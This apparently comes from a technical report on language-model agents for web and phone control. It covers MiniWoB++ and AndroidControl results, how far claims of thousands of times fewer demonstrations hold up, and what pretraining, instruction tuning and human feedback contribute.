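The 97 demonstrations are only part of the human work. The agent makes decisions through prompting, but Cho and colleagues also fine-tuned its two vision models on 1,768 labelled screenshots from MiniWoB++, the same benchmark used to test the agent. Two people spent ten hours collecting and labelling the screenshots, which involved carrying out each of the 73 tasks ten times by hand.

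Cho and colleagues also tested the contribution of each part of the prompt. The comparison is fairly clean because the rest of the agent stayed the same:

| Removed from the prompt | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|
| Instructions to review the situation and plan before acting | 2.3 points |
| Reasons for the demonstrated actions | 3.5 points |
| All demonstrations | 9.5 points |
| Both the demonstrations and the instructions to reason | 13.3 points |

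The demonstrations made a bigger difference than any other single part of the agent. Without them, the agent would still have succeeded in about 85% of attempts, so most of its ability on these tasks did not depend on them.

### Working without examples

*A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that is given no examples. It uses PaLM 2, a Google language model, with the same general instructions for every task. The agent plans all the actions it can take on the current screen in one go, executes them, and plans again when a new screen appears. Over 25 attempts at one checkbox task, this cut planning requests from 234 to 24.

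If an attempt fails, the agent receives a message saying so and tries the same instance again. Before retrying, the model has to identify its earliest mistake and suggest a replacement action, in the form "For action index=A, you should B". The software repeats the actions before the mistake and then forces the agent to take the suggested one. It also removes the labels of elements that the agent wrongly clicked, so the agent can't select them again. Li and colleagues added these restrictions because the model tended to repeat mistakes or alternate between two wrong actions, even after it had written down what to do differently.

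The agent's scores on 43 tasks average 88% at the first attempt and 94.5% within five. Li and colleagues also compared it with earlier agents on tasks that all of them had attempted:

| Agent | Task-specific examples | One screen, several steps (16 tasks) | Several screens (11 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebN-T5 | Fine-tuning data | 60.4% | 31.0% |
| CC-Net | Training data | 95.1% | 97.2% |
| RCI | In the prompt | 96.1% | 85.8% |
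| AdaPlanner | In the prompt | 96.5% | 89.7% |
| Zero-shot agent, first attempt | None | 95.3% | 73.5% |
| Zero-shot agent, with retries | None | 97.3% (3 attempts) | 87.3% (5 attempts) |

For tasks on a single screen, the examples made almost no difference. They seem to matter more when the agent has to explore several screens, where the zero-shot agent's first-attempt success rate was 12 points lower than RCI's. But the agents use different language models, and RCI and AdaPlanner also had the advantage of raw HTML, which in some tasks contains items that a user would see only after opening a menu or tab. Li and colleagues found such items in 5 of the 13 harder tasks they checked, and hid them from their own agent until it had taken the necessary action.

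One demonstration can provide information about an environment's peculiar rules, and so can a failed attempt. Asked to click a "text" widget, the agent couldn't know that the benchmark doesn't count a text input box as one, and it succeeded in only 64% of first attempts. After trying again, it reached 100%. Li and colleagues left out the terminal task because the imitation terminal accepts very few commands, while the model tended to use more sophisticated ones. In both cases the model understood the instruction but didn't know the rules.

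Retries were especially useful on tasks with several screens. In the search-engine task, success rose from 20% at the first attempt to 72% within five. Unlike the criticism of an RCI plan, these corrections respond to an actual failure. But success within five attempts is also easier to achieve, because the agent can retry the same instance and learns from the benchmark whether it has failed. An agent asked to send a real email wouldn't have five attempts.

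### Recent models on MiniWoB++

These agents date from 2023 and 2024, and their models are now several generations old. In 2024, *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* put MiniWoB and other web benchmarks into a common software framework and compared six general-purpose models on them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on almost all the benchmarks.

By October 2026, many MiniWoB++ tasks had become too easy for studying improvement. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested whether an agent could learn from its own mistakes, and found that its base agent, before any such learning, already had no room to improve on many kinds of task. The researchers chose four kinds on which it could still improve. It succeeded in 42 of 100 attempts at these, including 15 of 25 in the email inbox and 6 of 25 on a page of social media posts.

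Those scores are lower than the ones Li and colleagues reported in 2023 for their zero-shot agent, which handled the email inbox in 24 of 25 first attempts and the social media page in 17 of 25. The results are hard to compare because the agents used different models and different descriptions of the page. The number of items on a page can also matter a great deal. Li and colleagues' agent succeeded on the social media task 80% of the time with fewer than ten posts and 40% of the time with ten or more, while the RCI tests had used only three to six posts.

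*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that browser crashes, timeouts and faulty environments, rather than the model, still cause some failures in tests with BrowserGym. The paper's success rates count these failures against the agent.

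## How far does the claim of thousands of times fewer samples hold up?

Kim and colleagues report that RCI used 120 times fewer samples than WebN-T5 and 11,000 times fewer than CC-Net. Both figures are roughly right as comparisons of how many demonstrations people supplied for these tasks. They are much weaker evidence of how well a language model learns, because they leave out everything the model had learned before anyone showed it a MiniWoB++ task. The comparison with CC-Net also mixes different tasks, actions and ways of entering text.

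### Where the two ratios come from

CC-Net's 2.4 million demonstrations cover 104 tasks, which is about 23,000 per task. Dividing by 11,000 gives the number of examples that RCI must have used:

$$\frac{2{,}400{,}000/104}{11{,}000} \approx 2.1 \text{ per task}$$

This fits the paper's statement that RCI needs two to three demonstrations per task. WebN-T5's 12,000 demonstrations, however, are a total for all its tasks. Dividing by 120 gives 100, which only makes sense as a total too:

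$$\frac{12{,}000}{120} = 100, \qquad \frac{100}{55 \text{ tasks}} \approx 1.8 \text{ per task}$$

This fits another statement in the paper, that RCI uses fewer than two demonstrations per task on average. The paper's slides give a third version, "Less than 2~3 demonstration per task".

So the larger ratio seems to compare numbers per task and the smaller one totals. Even so, a count of 1.8 examples per task nearly produces both ratios. It gives about 12,700 for CC-Net and, for WebN-T5, 106 if the 12,000 demonstrations cover 62 tasks, as Gur and colleagues report, or 118 if they cover 56, as Zheng and colleagues do. The fit improves if we count only the recordings that CC-Net learned from. Humphreys and colleagues trained it on 2.2 million recordings, minus the roughly 5% that had failed, or about 20,100 per task, which makes the ratio 11,000. This could be a coincidence, but it means the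 two published ratios don't contradict each other.

Other researchers have counted RCI's examples and got lower numbers:

| Examples per task | Source of the count | Ratio to CC-Net | Ratio to WebN-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 | Zheng and colleagues | 17,500 | 147 |
| 1.75 (93 for 53 tasks) | Sun and colleagues | 13,200 | 110 |
| 2 | Kim and colleagues, lower figure | 11,500 | 97 |
| 3 | Kim and colleagues, upper figure | 7,700 | 65 |

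The ratios here use all 2.4 million of CC-Net's demonstrations and 62 tasks for WebN-T5. Adding or removing one or two examples changes the result by thousands, so "11,000" is more precise than the evidence supports.

Mixing totals with per-task numbers can cause much bigger errors. Sun and colleagues report that AdaPlanner needed 600 times fewer samples than CC-Net. They appear to have divided CC-Net's 23,000 demonstrations for one task by AdaPlanner's 38 demonstrations for all 53 tasks. With per-task numbers for both agents, the ratio is about 32,000, so the mistake understated AdaPlanner's advantage by a factor of 53. If we also count the 21 examples that AdaPlanner found for itself, the ratio is about 21,000.

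Gur and colleagues' claim that WebN-T5 used 192 times less data than CC-Net has a milder version of this problem. It compares totals, but CC-Net's data cover 104 tasks and WebN-T5's cover 62. Per task, WebN-T5 used about 119 times less data.

### Did the agents take the same test?

Kim and colleagues tested RCI on 55 of the 104 tasks that CC-Net had learned. They left out tasks whose pages were too long for their models and shortened some of the others, for example by putting fewer emails in the inbox. On flight booking, which has a very long page, CC-Net scored 0.87, the same as people, and Zheng and colleagues say that Synapse was the first agent to solve it by in-context learning. RCI can only click and type, so it also couldn't do the seven dragging tasks, on which CC-Net averaged 0.96.

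These 55 tasks aren't especially easy in general, since CC-Net averaged 94% on 53 of them, according to Sun and colleagues, and 93.5% on all 104. But the selection favours an agent that reads short pages as text and clicks on elements. Shortening the pages probably helped too, since the later zero-shot agent had much more trouble with long social media pages than with short ones.

When Humphreys and colleagues plotted the scores of earlier agents, they counted any task without a published result as zero. By that rule, RCI's 90.6% on 54 tasks would become 47% on all 104. This is too low an estimate of what RCI could do, because nobody had shown that it would fail every untested task. But it does show that RCI matched CC-Net on about half of what CC-Net had learned.

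None of this affects the number of examples per task, but CC-Net's demonstrations trained an agent that could also drag, highlight text and click on a point in a drawing.

### Different ways to click and type

RCI only has to name the page element to click, while CC-Net has to pick one of 2,601 pointer positions. CC-Net therefore had more to learn from its demonstrations.

Humphreys and colleagues tested a version of CC-Net that acted directly on page elements, and it did worse than the original. This comparison is inconclusive because the new version couldn't drag, highlight or click on a particular point, which made some tasks impossible, and because many of the mouse movements in the human recordings had no equivalent among its actions. They then added the element-based actions to the original ones and found no improvement. Simpler actions probably wouldn't have raised CC-Net's score much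 when it had millions of recordings. They might still have reduced the number of recordings it needed, but neither experiment measured that.

CC-Net's list of ready-made strings gave it an advantage in entering text. Humphreys and colleagues provided the list because learning to write text from occasional rewards alone is very hard.

CC-Net leads RCI by about three percentage points when it has the list and trails by six when it doesn't. The version without the list learned from the human recordings an odd solution of highlighting words in the instruction and dragging them into the text box.

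The comparison without the list is more useful to someone automating a real task, because ordinary software doesn't provide a list of possible answers. It also compares an agent that had learned to write from an enormous amount of text with one that had never learned to write. The 2.4 million demonstrations are the same in both comparisons.

These problems hardly affect the 120-fold ratio, because WebN-T5 also selects elements by number and writes its own text. But it has 3 billion parameters and had no instruction tuning before its fine-tuning on MiniWoB, while RCI used much more capable models. The ratio therefore reflects the difference in models as well as the difference between prompting and fine-tuning.

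### Work that doesn't count as a demonstration

Kim and colleagues adjusted RCI to individual tasks, using GPT-4 for only some and dropping one of the grounding steps for the dialog-box task `click-dialog-2`. The published code allows such changes. Ecosyste.ms' *RCI Agent for MiniWoB++* (2023), a copy of the project's description, lists the number of rounds of criticism and the adjustment to the page as settings for each run. Zheng and colleagues point out that RCI also uses a fixed table to match examples to tasks. Somebody therefore has to identify the task before the agent starts.

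Researchers need judgement and usually some trial runs to choose a model or a prompt for each task, and those runs aren't included in the count of demonstrations. CC-Net also benefited from this kind of work, because Humphreys and colleagues tuned it by hand, though they trained one agent with the same settings for all 104 tasks.

An experiment by Gur and colleagues gives an idea of how much such work can contribute. They asked PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, to classify web page elements into categories such as "email" or "password", with one example per category in the prompt. Its accuracy was 45.6%. They then made three changes by hand:

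- A dictionary that converts the model's paraphrases into the official category names raised accuracy to 52.1%.
- Reordering the words in its answers, such as changing "name_first" to "first_name", raised it to 57.9%.
- Removing irrelevant code from the examples raised it to 64.2%.

The number of labelled examples per category stayed at one throughout, so by the usual count this gain of nearly 19 points required no additional data, but it relied on the researchers' time and their knowledge of the test.

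The ratio changes if we count hours of human work instead of demonstrations. CC-Net's recordings took about 61 hours per task. Cho and colleagues recorded the 97 demonstrations for their screenshot agent, CAAP, in about two hours, or 1.6 minutes for each of 73 tasks, which is around 2,200 times less. If we add the ten hours spent collecting and labelling screenshots for CAAP's vision models, the ratio falls to about 370, or about 200 if the two people involved each worked ten hours. These figures leave out the time spent designing the prompts and, for CC-Net, the network.

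CAAP is a useful comparison because, like CC-Net, it controls the mouse and keyboard. Its reduction in hours of demonstration is smaller than its reduction in the number of demonstrations, partly because each CAAP demonstration took over a minute, while CC-Net's participants took nine or ten seconds per recording.

### Data from before the task

The biggest omission from the sample count is pretraining. OpenAI hasn't published what went into gpt-3.5-turbo or GPT-4, but Gur and colleagues list the proportions of training data for some of Google's models from that period. Code made up 5% of PaLM's training text and HTML 0.875%. Code made up 12.5% of LaMDA's.

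Exposure to HTML during pretraining isn't essential if the model is later fine-tuned. T5's pretraining text contained no code, yet after fine-tuning it classified 87.7% of page elements correctly, compared with 88.7% for a PaLM model twenty times larger. But T5 was fine-tuned on thousands of web pages. A prompted model gets only a few, so it depends more on HTML in its pretraining data.

The count also leaves out the human feedback that OpenAI used to train RCI's models, and much of what CC-Net needed. Humphreys and colleagues report scores after two billion frames of training, and CC-Net's own attempts required a reward function for every task. RCI did not learn through such attempts. A full count would therefore add a great deal to both sides, but words of text, people's ratings of answers, and frames of practice can't be converted into a common unit.

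### Had the models already seen the benchmark?

The MiniWoB++ code, including the page templates and the programs that assign rewards, has been public since 2018, as have the 12,000 human demonstrations that Gur and colleagues used. A language model's training data from the web may include some of this material, in which case the model was exposed to the tasks before it was given two or three examples in the prompt.

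Humphreys and colleagues point out that the possible versions of the tasks far outnumber even their recordings, so a model is unlikely to be able to remember the answers. But it could remember how a page works, such as which commands the imitation terminal accepts, and that would help with every version.

There is some evidence against this. The zero-shot agent built on PaLM 2 didn't know the benchmark's peculiar rules for widgets and terminal commands, which a model that had learned the code well would probably have known. But this is only one model, and RCI didn't use it. A better test would use tasks written after the model's training data were collected.

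The problem is more serious for recent models. RCI's code has been on GitHub since April 2023, and it includes worked examples for the tasks. Training data collected since then may include the demonstrations that earlier researchers had to put in the prompt.

Developers now often test models with no examples. EvalScope, a toolkit for evaluating models, runs 125 MiniWoB tasks this way by default. When the prompt contains no demonstrations, the ratio of CC-Net's data to the prompted agent's data is infinite. That doesn't mean the model learned to use a web page from nothing, and a ratio based on two examples calls for the same caution.

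### When is it fair to ignore pretraining?

The usual reply is that pretraining is a shared cost. A developer trains the model once, and people then use it for a vast number of purposes. If $P$ is the amount of pretraining data, $N$ is the number of tasks that the model serves and $k$ is the number of examples for each one, then the data per task are

$$\frac{P}{N} + k$$

As $N$ grows, each task's share of $P$ shrinks and the number of samples per task approaches $k$. This is the right way to count for a company that wants to automate hundreds of new office tasks with an existing model, because the company only has to supply $k$ for each task. It didn't pay to collect $P$, and training its own agent instead wouldn't save any of it.

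The reply depends on the new tasks being similar enough to the model's pretraining data. Two examples may be enough for a login form, since login forms are common on the web, but may not be enough for a company's private software if its buttons and rules appear nowhere in that data. The reply also wouldn't apply to someone who had to pretrain a model just to do 104 small web tasks.

The difference in sample counts doesn't support claims about learning ability. People can do most MiniWoB++ tasks without seeing a demonstration because they have used computers for years. Humphreys and colleagues found that their participants did need training for the terminal task, which most had never encountered in any form. A person's success on the first attempt at a login form reflects past experience, and so does a language model's. CC-Net had to get that experience from demonstrations and its own practice.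 To find out which method learns more from each example, researchers would have to start from the same model and give both methods the same examples.

### How large is the saving?

What holds up is a large saving in demonstrations collected for a specific task. RCI used between 1.3 and 3 per task, depending on who was counting. Later prompted agents were in much the same range: Cho and colleagues report 1.48 on a set of 67 tasks, and Synapse used 3.45 on 64 tasks, including flight booking. The size of the saving depends mainly on the trained agent chosen for comparison:

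| Trained agent | Demonstrations per task | Saving with 1.3 to 3.5 examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CC-Net | 20,000 to 23,000 | About 6,000 to 17,000 times |
| WebN-T5 | 190 to 210 | About 55 to 160 times |
| Workflow agent of Liu and colleagues | Up to 10 | At most about 8 times |

WebN-T5 succeeded only about half the time, so training it to RCI's level would have taken more data, and the saving at equal performance would be larger than the table shows. The workflow agent averaged 86% in Sun and colleagues' comparison, not far below RCI's 91%, though it has no published score for some of the tasks, including the terminal. Compared with that agent, prompting saves only a handful of demonstrations per task and mainly saves practice runs and reward functions.

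## What do instruction tuning and human feedback contribute?

After pretraining gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the main models behind RCI, OpenAI trained them in two further ways. Instruction tuning uses requests paired with good answers, and human feedback training uses people's preferences between answers. GPT-3, which had neither kind of training, performed poorly when Kim and colleagues ran RCI on it. Later experiments suggest that GPT-3 may have contained more knowledge of the tasks than it could output in the required form, and that tuning also makes agents more reliable. Evidence is mixed on whether tuning helps a model understand web pages, and no experiment here tests human feedback on its own.

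### From continuing a text to following an instruction

A base model has learned only to continue text. RCI suits such a model fairly well because it prompts for each action with an unfinished sentence: "Based on the current plan and task, the next proper instruction should be". If the plan is to forward Bob's email, one likely continuation is a command to click on the message. Another is "to open the email from Bob, which is near the top", which is grammatical but isn't a command the software can execute.

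A base model may also continue past the command and invent the next page and the next action, because the text so far looks like a log. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 base models as agents, and its software had to cut off the output whenever a model began to write the environment's reply.

RCI's request for criticism, something like "Find problems with this plan", is a worse fit for a base model. On the web, such an instruction might come from a worksheet, where the most likely continuation is another exercise.

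Instruction tuning changes which continuations are likely, so that the model tends to answer a request and then end its turn. It uses the same loss as the supervised fine-tuning of agents, but the training data are answers to many kinds of request instead of actions on a page.

Human feedback training begins with people comparing answers to the same request. A separate network, the reward model $r_\phi$, learns to predict their preferences by minimising

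$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ is the answer that people preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $\sigma$ converts the difference between their scores into a probability. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

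where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the instruction-tuned model and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. The reward is for an answer that people would like, not for a task completed on a computer.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way with about 40 contractors:

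| Stage | What people supplied | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A written answer to each prompt | About 13,000 |
| Reward model | A ranking of four to nine answers to each prompt | About 33,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Only the prompts | About 31,000 |

Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs to compare and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings contain somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. There are about as many written answers as public demonstrations for MiniWoB (12,000), but the answers mostly concern writing, answering questions and similar text tasks. OpenAI hasn't published the equivalent numbers for gpt-3.5-turbo or GPT-4.

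### Three OpenAI models on nine tasks

Kim and colleagues compared three models on nine MiniWoB++ tasks. They sorted the tasks into three levels of difficulty by how often gpt-3.5-turbo succeeded:

| Level | Tasks | Average for gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (90% or more) | Click a shape, click a widget, enter a date | 97% |
| Medium (60% to 90%) | Tick boxes by meaning, find a link in folded sections, find a link in tabs | 69% |
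| Hard (under 60%) | A harder search through tabs, count shapes, guess a number | 39% |

They concluded that language models struggle with these tasks if they haven't had instruction tuning. But the three models differ in several other ways:

| Model | Label in the comparison | Text limit | Parameters | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | 2,049 tokens | 175 billion | None |
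| text-davinci-002 | InstructGPT-3 | 4,097 tokens | Undisclosed | Fine-tuning on people's answers and on model answers that people rated highly |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | InstructGPT-3 + RLHF | 4,096 tokens | Undisclosed | Instruction tuning and human feedback training |

According to OpenAI's model index for researchers, text-davinci-002 was already trained on people's ratings, although not through reinforcement learning. Comparing it with gpt-3.5-turbo therefore doesn't show the effect of first adding human feedback. The index also lists text-davinci-002 as a descendant of code-davinci-002, a model for writing code. RCI identifies page elements in XPath, a notation for locating parts of a page's code, and defines the permitted actions with regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text. Training on code could therefore account for some of the difference between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002.

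GPT-3 also had half as much room for RCI's long prompt and the reply, which could take up to 256 tokens. Gur, Furuta and colleagues (2023), in *A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis*, put the average simulated page at about 500 tokens. Such a page would fill more than a quarter of the space GPT-3 had left for input.

The levels of difficulty make it hard to tell where tuning helps most, because they are defined by gpt-3.5-turbo's own scores: at least 90% on every easy task and below 60% on every hard one. If GPT-3 did better than gpt-3.5-turbo on some task, that task would probably be in the hard group. The harder search through tabs may not belong in that group, since its score is 56% in the list that defines the levels but 76% in the paper's full results. The other two hard tasks depend on information missing from RCI's prompt, which instruction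 tuning can't supply.

A more basic problem with this comparison is that success rates don't distinguish a model that understands the page but writes its actions in the wrong form from one that understands nothing. Both fail, because an attempt fails at once if the software still can't execute an action after the model has tried to repair it. Kim and colleagues concede that GPT-3 might have done better with more elaborate prompts, because they had seen it handle HTML, regular expressions and reasoning competently.

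### The same network with and without instruction tuning

A better test is to take one pretrained network, instruction-tune a copy, and then fine-tune both versions on the same demonstrations. Two studies did this on the same 56 MiniWoB++ tasks. Both used Flan, a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions, and neither used human feedback.

Furuta and colleagues compared T5 with Flan-T5 while developing WebGUM. Gur and colleagues compared LongT5, a version of T5 for long inputs, with a copy they had tuned on Flan.

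| Network | Demonstrations | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL | 347,000 from models | 49.8% | 75.5% | +25.7 points |
| LongT5-Base | 12,000 from people | 53.8% | 54.1% | +0.3 points |
| LongT5-Large | 12,000 from people | 56.3% | 56.1% | −0.2 points |
| LongT5-XL | 12,000 from people | 60.4% | 61.1% | +0.7 points |

Each score comes from 100 attempts per task, or 5,600 in all. Chance variation in the test attempts alone gives the difference between two scores a standard error of up to 0.9 points, so the LongT5 results are consistent with no effect. The gain for T5 is far too large to be explained by this variation. However, Furuta and colleagues trained each model only once, and it is odd that plain T5 scored only 1.4 points higher than WebN-T5 with 29 times as many demonstrations, since both start from the same size of T5.

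The results can both be right, because instruction tuning wasn't the only thing that differed between the studies. Another difference was where the demonstrations came from. A fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL had produced the 347,000 demonstrations, which may have favoured Flan-T5 over T5 because it was learning from successful attempts by a model like itself.

The source of the demonstrations seems to matter. Flan-T5-Base reached 55.7% in the WebGUM study with 2,800 demonstrations from a model, but only 35.3% in the HTML-T5 study by Gur and colleagues with 12,000 demonstrations from people. The scores differed by about 20 points even though the model had the same instruction tuning in both studies.

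The networks also differ in how well they handle pages. LongT5-Base, with no instruction tuning, scored 53.6% on the 12,000 human demonstrations, compared with 35.3% for Flan-T5-Base. LongT5's attention mechanism, which determines how each part of the input affects the others, combines nearby text with a summary of the whole page. Instruction tuning might partly make up for T5's weak handling of pages and so help LongT5 less.

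An experiment by Furuta and colleagues gives this explanation some support. They fine-tuned T5-XL and Flan-T5-XL to answer questions about snippets of real web pages. Flan-T5-XL gave exactly the right answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.9% for T5-XL. This 5-point advantage in reading pages is much smaller than the 25.7-point advantage on MiniWoB++. Settling the question would require training T5-XL and Flan-T5-XL on the human demonstrations, and both versions of LongT5 on the larger set.

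Further pretraining on web pages was more useful than instruction tuning in the HTML-T5 study. Gur and colleagues took 3.41 million extracts from web pages and trained LongT5 to fill in missing stretches of their code. The resulting model, HTML-T5-XL, scored 67.1% when trained on the 12,000 human demonstrations, 6.7 points more than LongT5-XL. When trained on the 347,000 demonstrations from WebGUM, it scored 85.6%, about ten points more than Flan-T5-XL. So a model can learn to do these tasks well without instruction tuning if it is trained on many demonstrations. The results are weaker evidence about prompted models, which must work out how to write an action from only a few examples.

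### Can examples in the prompt replace tuning?

If a base model mainly needs to be shown what kind of text to write, a few examples might be enough. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this for ordinary chat in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They found that a tuned model's next token was usually the one the base model ranked most likely, and that many of the differences were matters of style. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three fixed question-and-answer examples before each new question. On their tests, some base models with this prompt matched or outperformed their tuned versions.

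Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that URIAL still fell short of instruction tuning on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, especially for the stronger base models. Carefully chosen additional examples narrowed the gap. Neither paper tested an agent, whose output has to be an exact command as well as a helpful answer.

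WebShop offers a closer test. It simulates an online shop in which the agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. Furuta and colleagues list these results:

| Agent | Method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B, a base model | One example without reasoning | 30.1% |
| PaLM-540B, a base model | One example with reasoning | 40.0% |
| Early agent built on smaller language models | Imitation | 29.1% |
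| T5-XL | Fine-tuning | 29.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL | Fine-tuning | 45.0% |

With one example, a large base model matched agents trained for this shop, and when the example included reasoning, the model did much better than most of them. Instruction tuning was evidently not essential for prompting to work. It was still useful, since Flan-T5-XL beat PaLM with less than a hundredth of the parameters, but only after fine-tuning on the task.

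### Writing actions in the right form

The tests of Oh and colleagues in October 2026 are the most direct evidence on format. They compared base models with versions that had been through post-training, which means all the training after pretraining. To run the base models, they wrote a simple harness, a layer of software that explains how to write a tool call, stops the model at the end of the call and converts its text into an action. The harness contains no solved tasks. These are the averages for eight pairs of models:

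| Test | Base model without harness | Base model with harness | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, one attempt | 5.6% | 15.6% | 42.8% |
| Tool calls, best of 32 attempts | 15.2% | 49.1% | 61.9% |
| WebShop, one attempt | 6.3% | 9.7% | 27.2% |
| WebShop, best of 32 attempts | 39.5% | 49.2% | 51.8% |

Without the harness, six of the eight base models scored zero on tool calls. One of them, Google's Gemma-4-31B, scored 32.8% with the harness, with no change to its weights. Its post-trained version scored 78.0% in its usual format but only 7.5% with the harness, less than the base model did. A comparison that uses one prompt for every model, as RCI's did, can therefore favour whichever model the prompt suits.

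Even small changes in layout have large effects. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether base models could fix bugs in real software by continuing a log of the work so far. On a sample of 100 bugs, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B succeeded 4% of the time when the log was in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% of the time when the log combined ordinary text with tags around the commands. These results make Kim and colleagues' explanation for GPT-3's failures more plausible, although GPT-3 was a much weaker model.

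General instruction tuning isn't necessarily the best way to teach a format either. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave AI agents ten hours to train small base models for particular tests. The agents got Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of tool calls, while Google's own instruction-tuned version scored 67%. Google had tuned its version for a wide range of uses, whereas the agents trained theirs for only this test.

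### Understanding the task

With the harness, base models succeeded about a third as often as post-trained models on a single WebShop attempt, but almost as often with 32 attempts. They could often complete the purchase, but rarely did so on the first attempt. Luck doesn't explain this, since the weakest base model succeeded on only 2.5% of tasks even with 32 attempts.

The results for Gemma-4-31B show what post-training changed. Oh and colleagues ran each WebShop task 128 times:

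| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success every time | 0.0% of tasks | 26.0% of tasks |
| Success some of the time | 87.6% of tasks | 30.0% of tasks |
| Success never | 12.4% of tasks | 44.0% of tasks |

Post-training made the model more consistent in both its successes and its failures. For someone who wants to buy a single product, the post-trained model is clearly better. The base model's wider range is useful only if something can check its attempts and pick a good one before the purchase.

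We can't infer from these comparisons how much GPT-3 understood, because today's base models have often seen far more relevant material. Qin and colleagues followed one of their own models through pretraining. In one stage, they added better general data, including questions, answers and instructions. The share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%, but the model still fixed only 10% of the bugs. In the next stage, they added records of agents at work and let the model take in longer text, and it fixed 27%. The instruction data seem to have helped mainly with producing valid tool calls, and the agent records with fixing bugs, though each stage also changed other things.

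*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) also found that, for agents that search for information, extra pretraining on agent data improved the final agent with each of three fine-tuning datasets, but the choice of dataset still made a large difference. A recent model's ability to use a website may therefore come from either stage of its training. "Post-training" may also include practice on agent tasks, so the gap between Oh and colleagues' base and post-trained models doesn't measure the effect of instruction tuning and human feedback alone.

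### Correcting mistakes

RCI depends on the model criticising its own plan, and a tuned model will do so when asked. That doesn't mean its criticism is right. Kim and colleagues tested this separately by having gpt-3.5-turbo review its answers to arithmetic and common-sense questions:

| Questions | First answer | After self-criticism alone | After self-criticism that stops at the correct answer |
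|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 78.0% | 72.8% | 85.4% |
| Common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 64.6% | 46.1% | 68.1% |

When gpt-3.5-turbo reviewed its answers without outside feedback, it often replaced right answers with wrong ones. It improved only when the software compared each answer with the correct one and ended the review as soon as they matched. Instruction tuning and human feedback had trained the model to carry out a review, but not to detect reliably when an answer needed changing.

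Post-trained models are better than base models at recovering from a visible failure. In Qin and colleagues' bug-fixing experiments, the base models ran tests in most of their attempts, but the base version of Qwen3.5-35B made a valid new edit after a failed test only 32% of the time, compared with 64% for the post-trained version. The figures for MiMo-V2.5 were 28% and 57%. The base models used a different interface and started from the first three steps of another model's attempt, so tuning may not account for the whole difference.

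## How many demonstrations does fine-tuning need before it beats prompting?

Recordings of people using an app can go in a prompt or be used to train a model, and Li and colleagues compared the two on Android phones. When the agent had to work out the steps itself, training overtook prompting somewhere between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations. When a person spelled out each step, training on only five demonstrations did about as well as the best prompt. But even after training on 13,604 demonstrations, the agent was far too unreliable for everyday use, particularly in unfamiliar apps, and the number needed is projected to be in the millions. Later projects made large gains with a few hundred human demonstrations, mostly by having a stronger model add to them.

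### The AndroidControl experiment

Li and colleagues spent a year collecting the AndroidControl dataset. Twenty annotators chose apps, wrote down goals such as "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am", and carried them out on real phones. Before each action, they typed a short description of it, such as "set the hours to 6". The 15,283 demonstrations cover 14,548 different tasks in 833 apps and average 5.5 steps.

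These two kinds of text allow two tests. With a high-level instruction, the agent receives only the goal and has to decide what to do next. With a low-level instruction, it also receives the description of the next step, so what remains is mostly grounding.

Both tests use recordings instead of a live phone. The agent receives a text description of a screen and the annotator's actions so far, and must name the next action. Step accuracy is the share of its answers that match what the annotator did. A click counts as correct if it lands anywhere inside the right element, and a few pairs of actions are treated as equivalent, such as going back and clicking an on-screen "Back" button.

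Li and colleagues fine-tuned one model, Google's PaLM 2S, with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The few-shot agents used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can take in a million tokens, so there was room for a hundred examples. These are the main results for apps and tasks like those in the training data:

| Method | Model | Demonstrations | High-level | Low-level |
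|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 24.4% | 50.2% |
| Simple prompt with examples | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 41.8% | 50.2% |
| Simple prompt with examples | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 40.2% | 50.8% |
| Simple prompt with examples | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 39.5% | 53.3% |
| Prompt that asks for reasoning | GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 42.1% | 55.0% |
| Prompt from an earlier Android study | PaLM 2L | 0 | 19.5% | 56.7% |
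| Simple prompt | PaLM 2S | 0 | 19.5% | 45.5% |
| Fine-tuning | PaLM 2S | 5 | 30.3% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning | PaLM 2S | 100 | 39.8% | 62.8% |
| Fine-tuning | PaLM 2S | 1,000 | 54.8% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuning | PaLM 2S | 10,000 | 69.6% | 81.9% |
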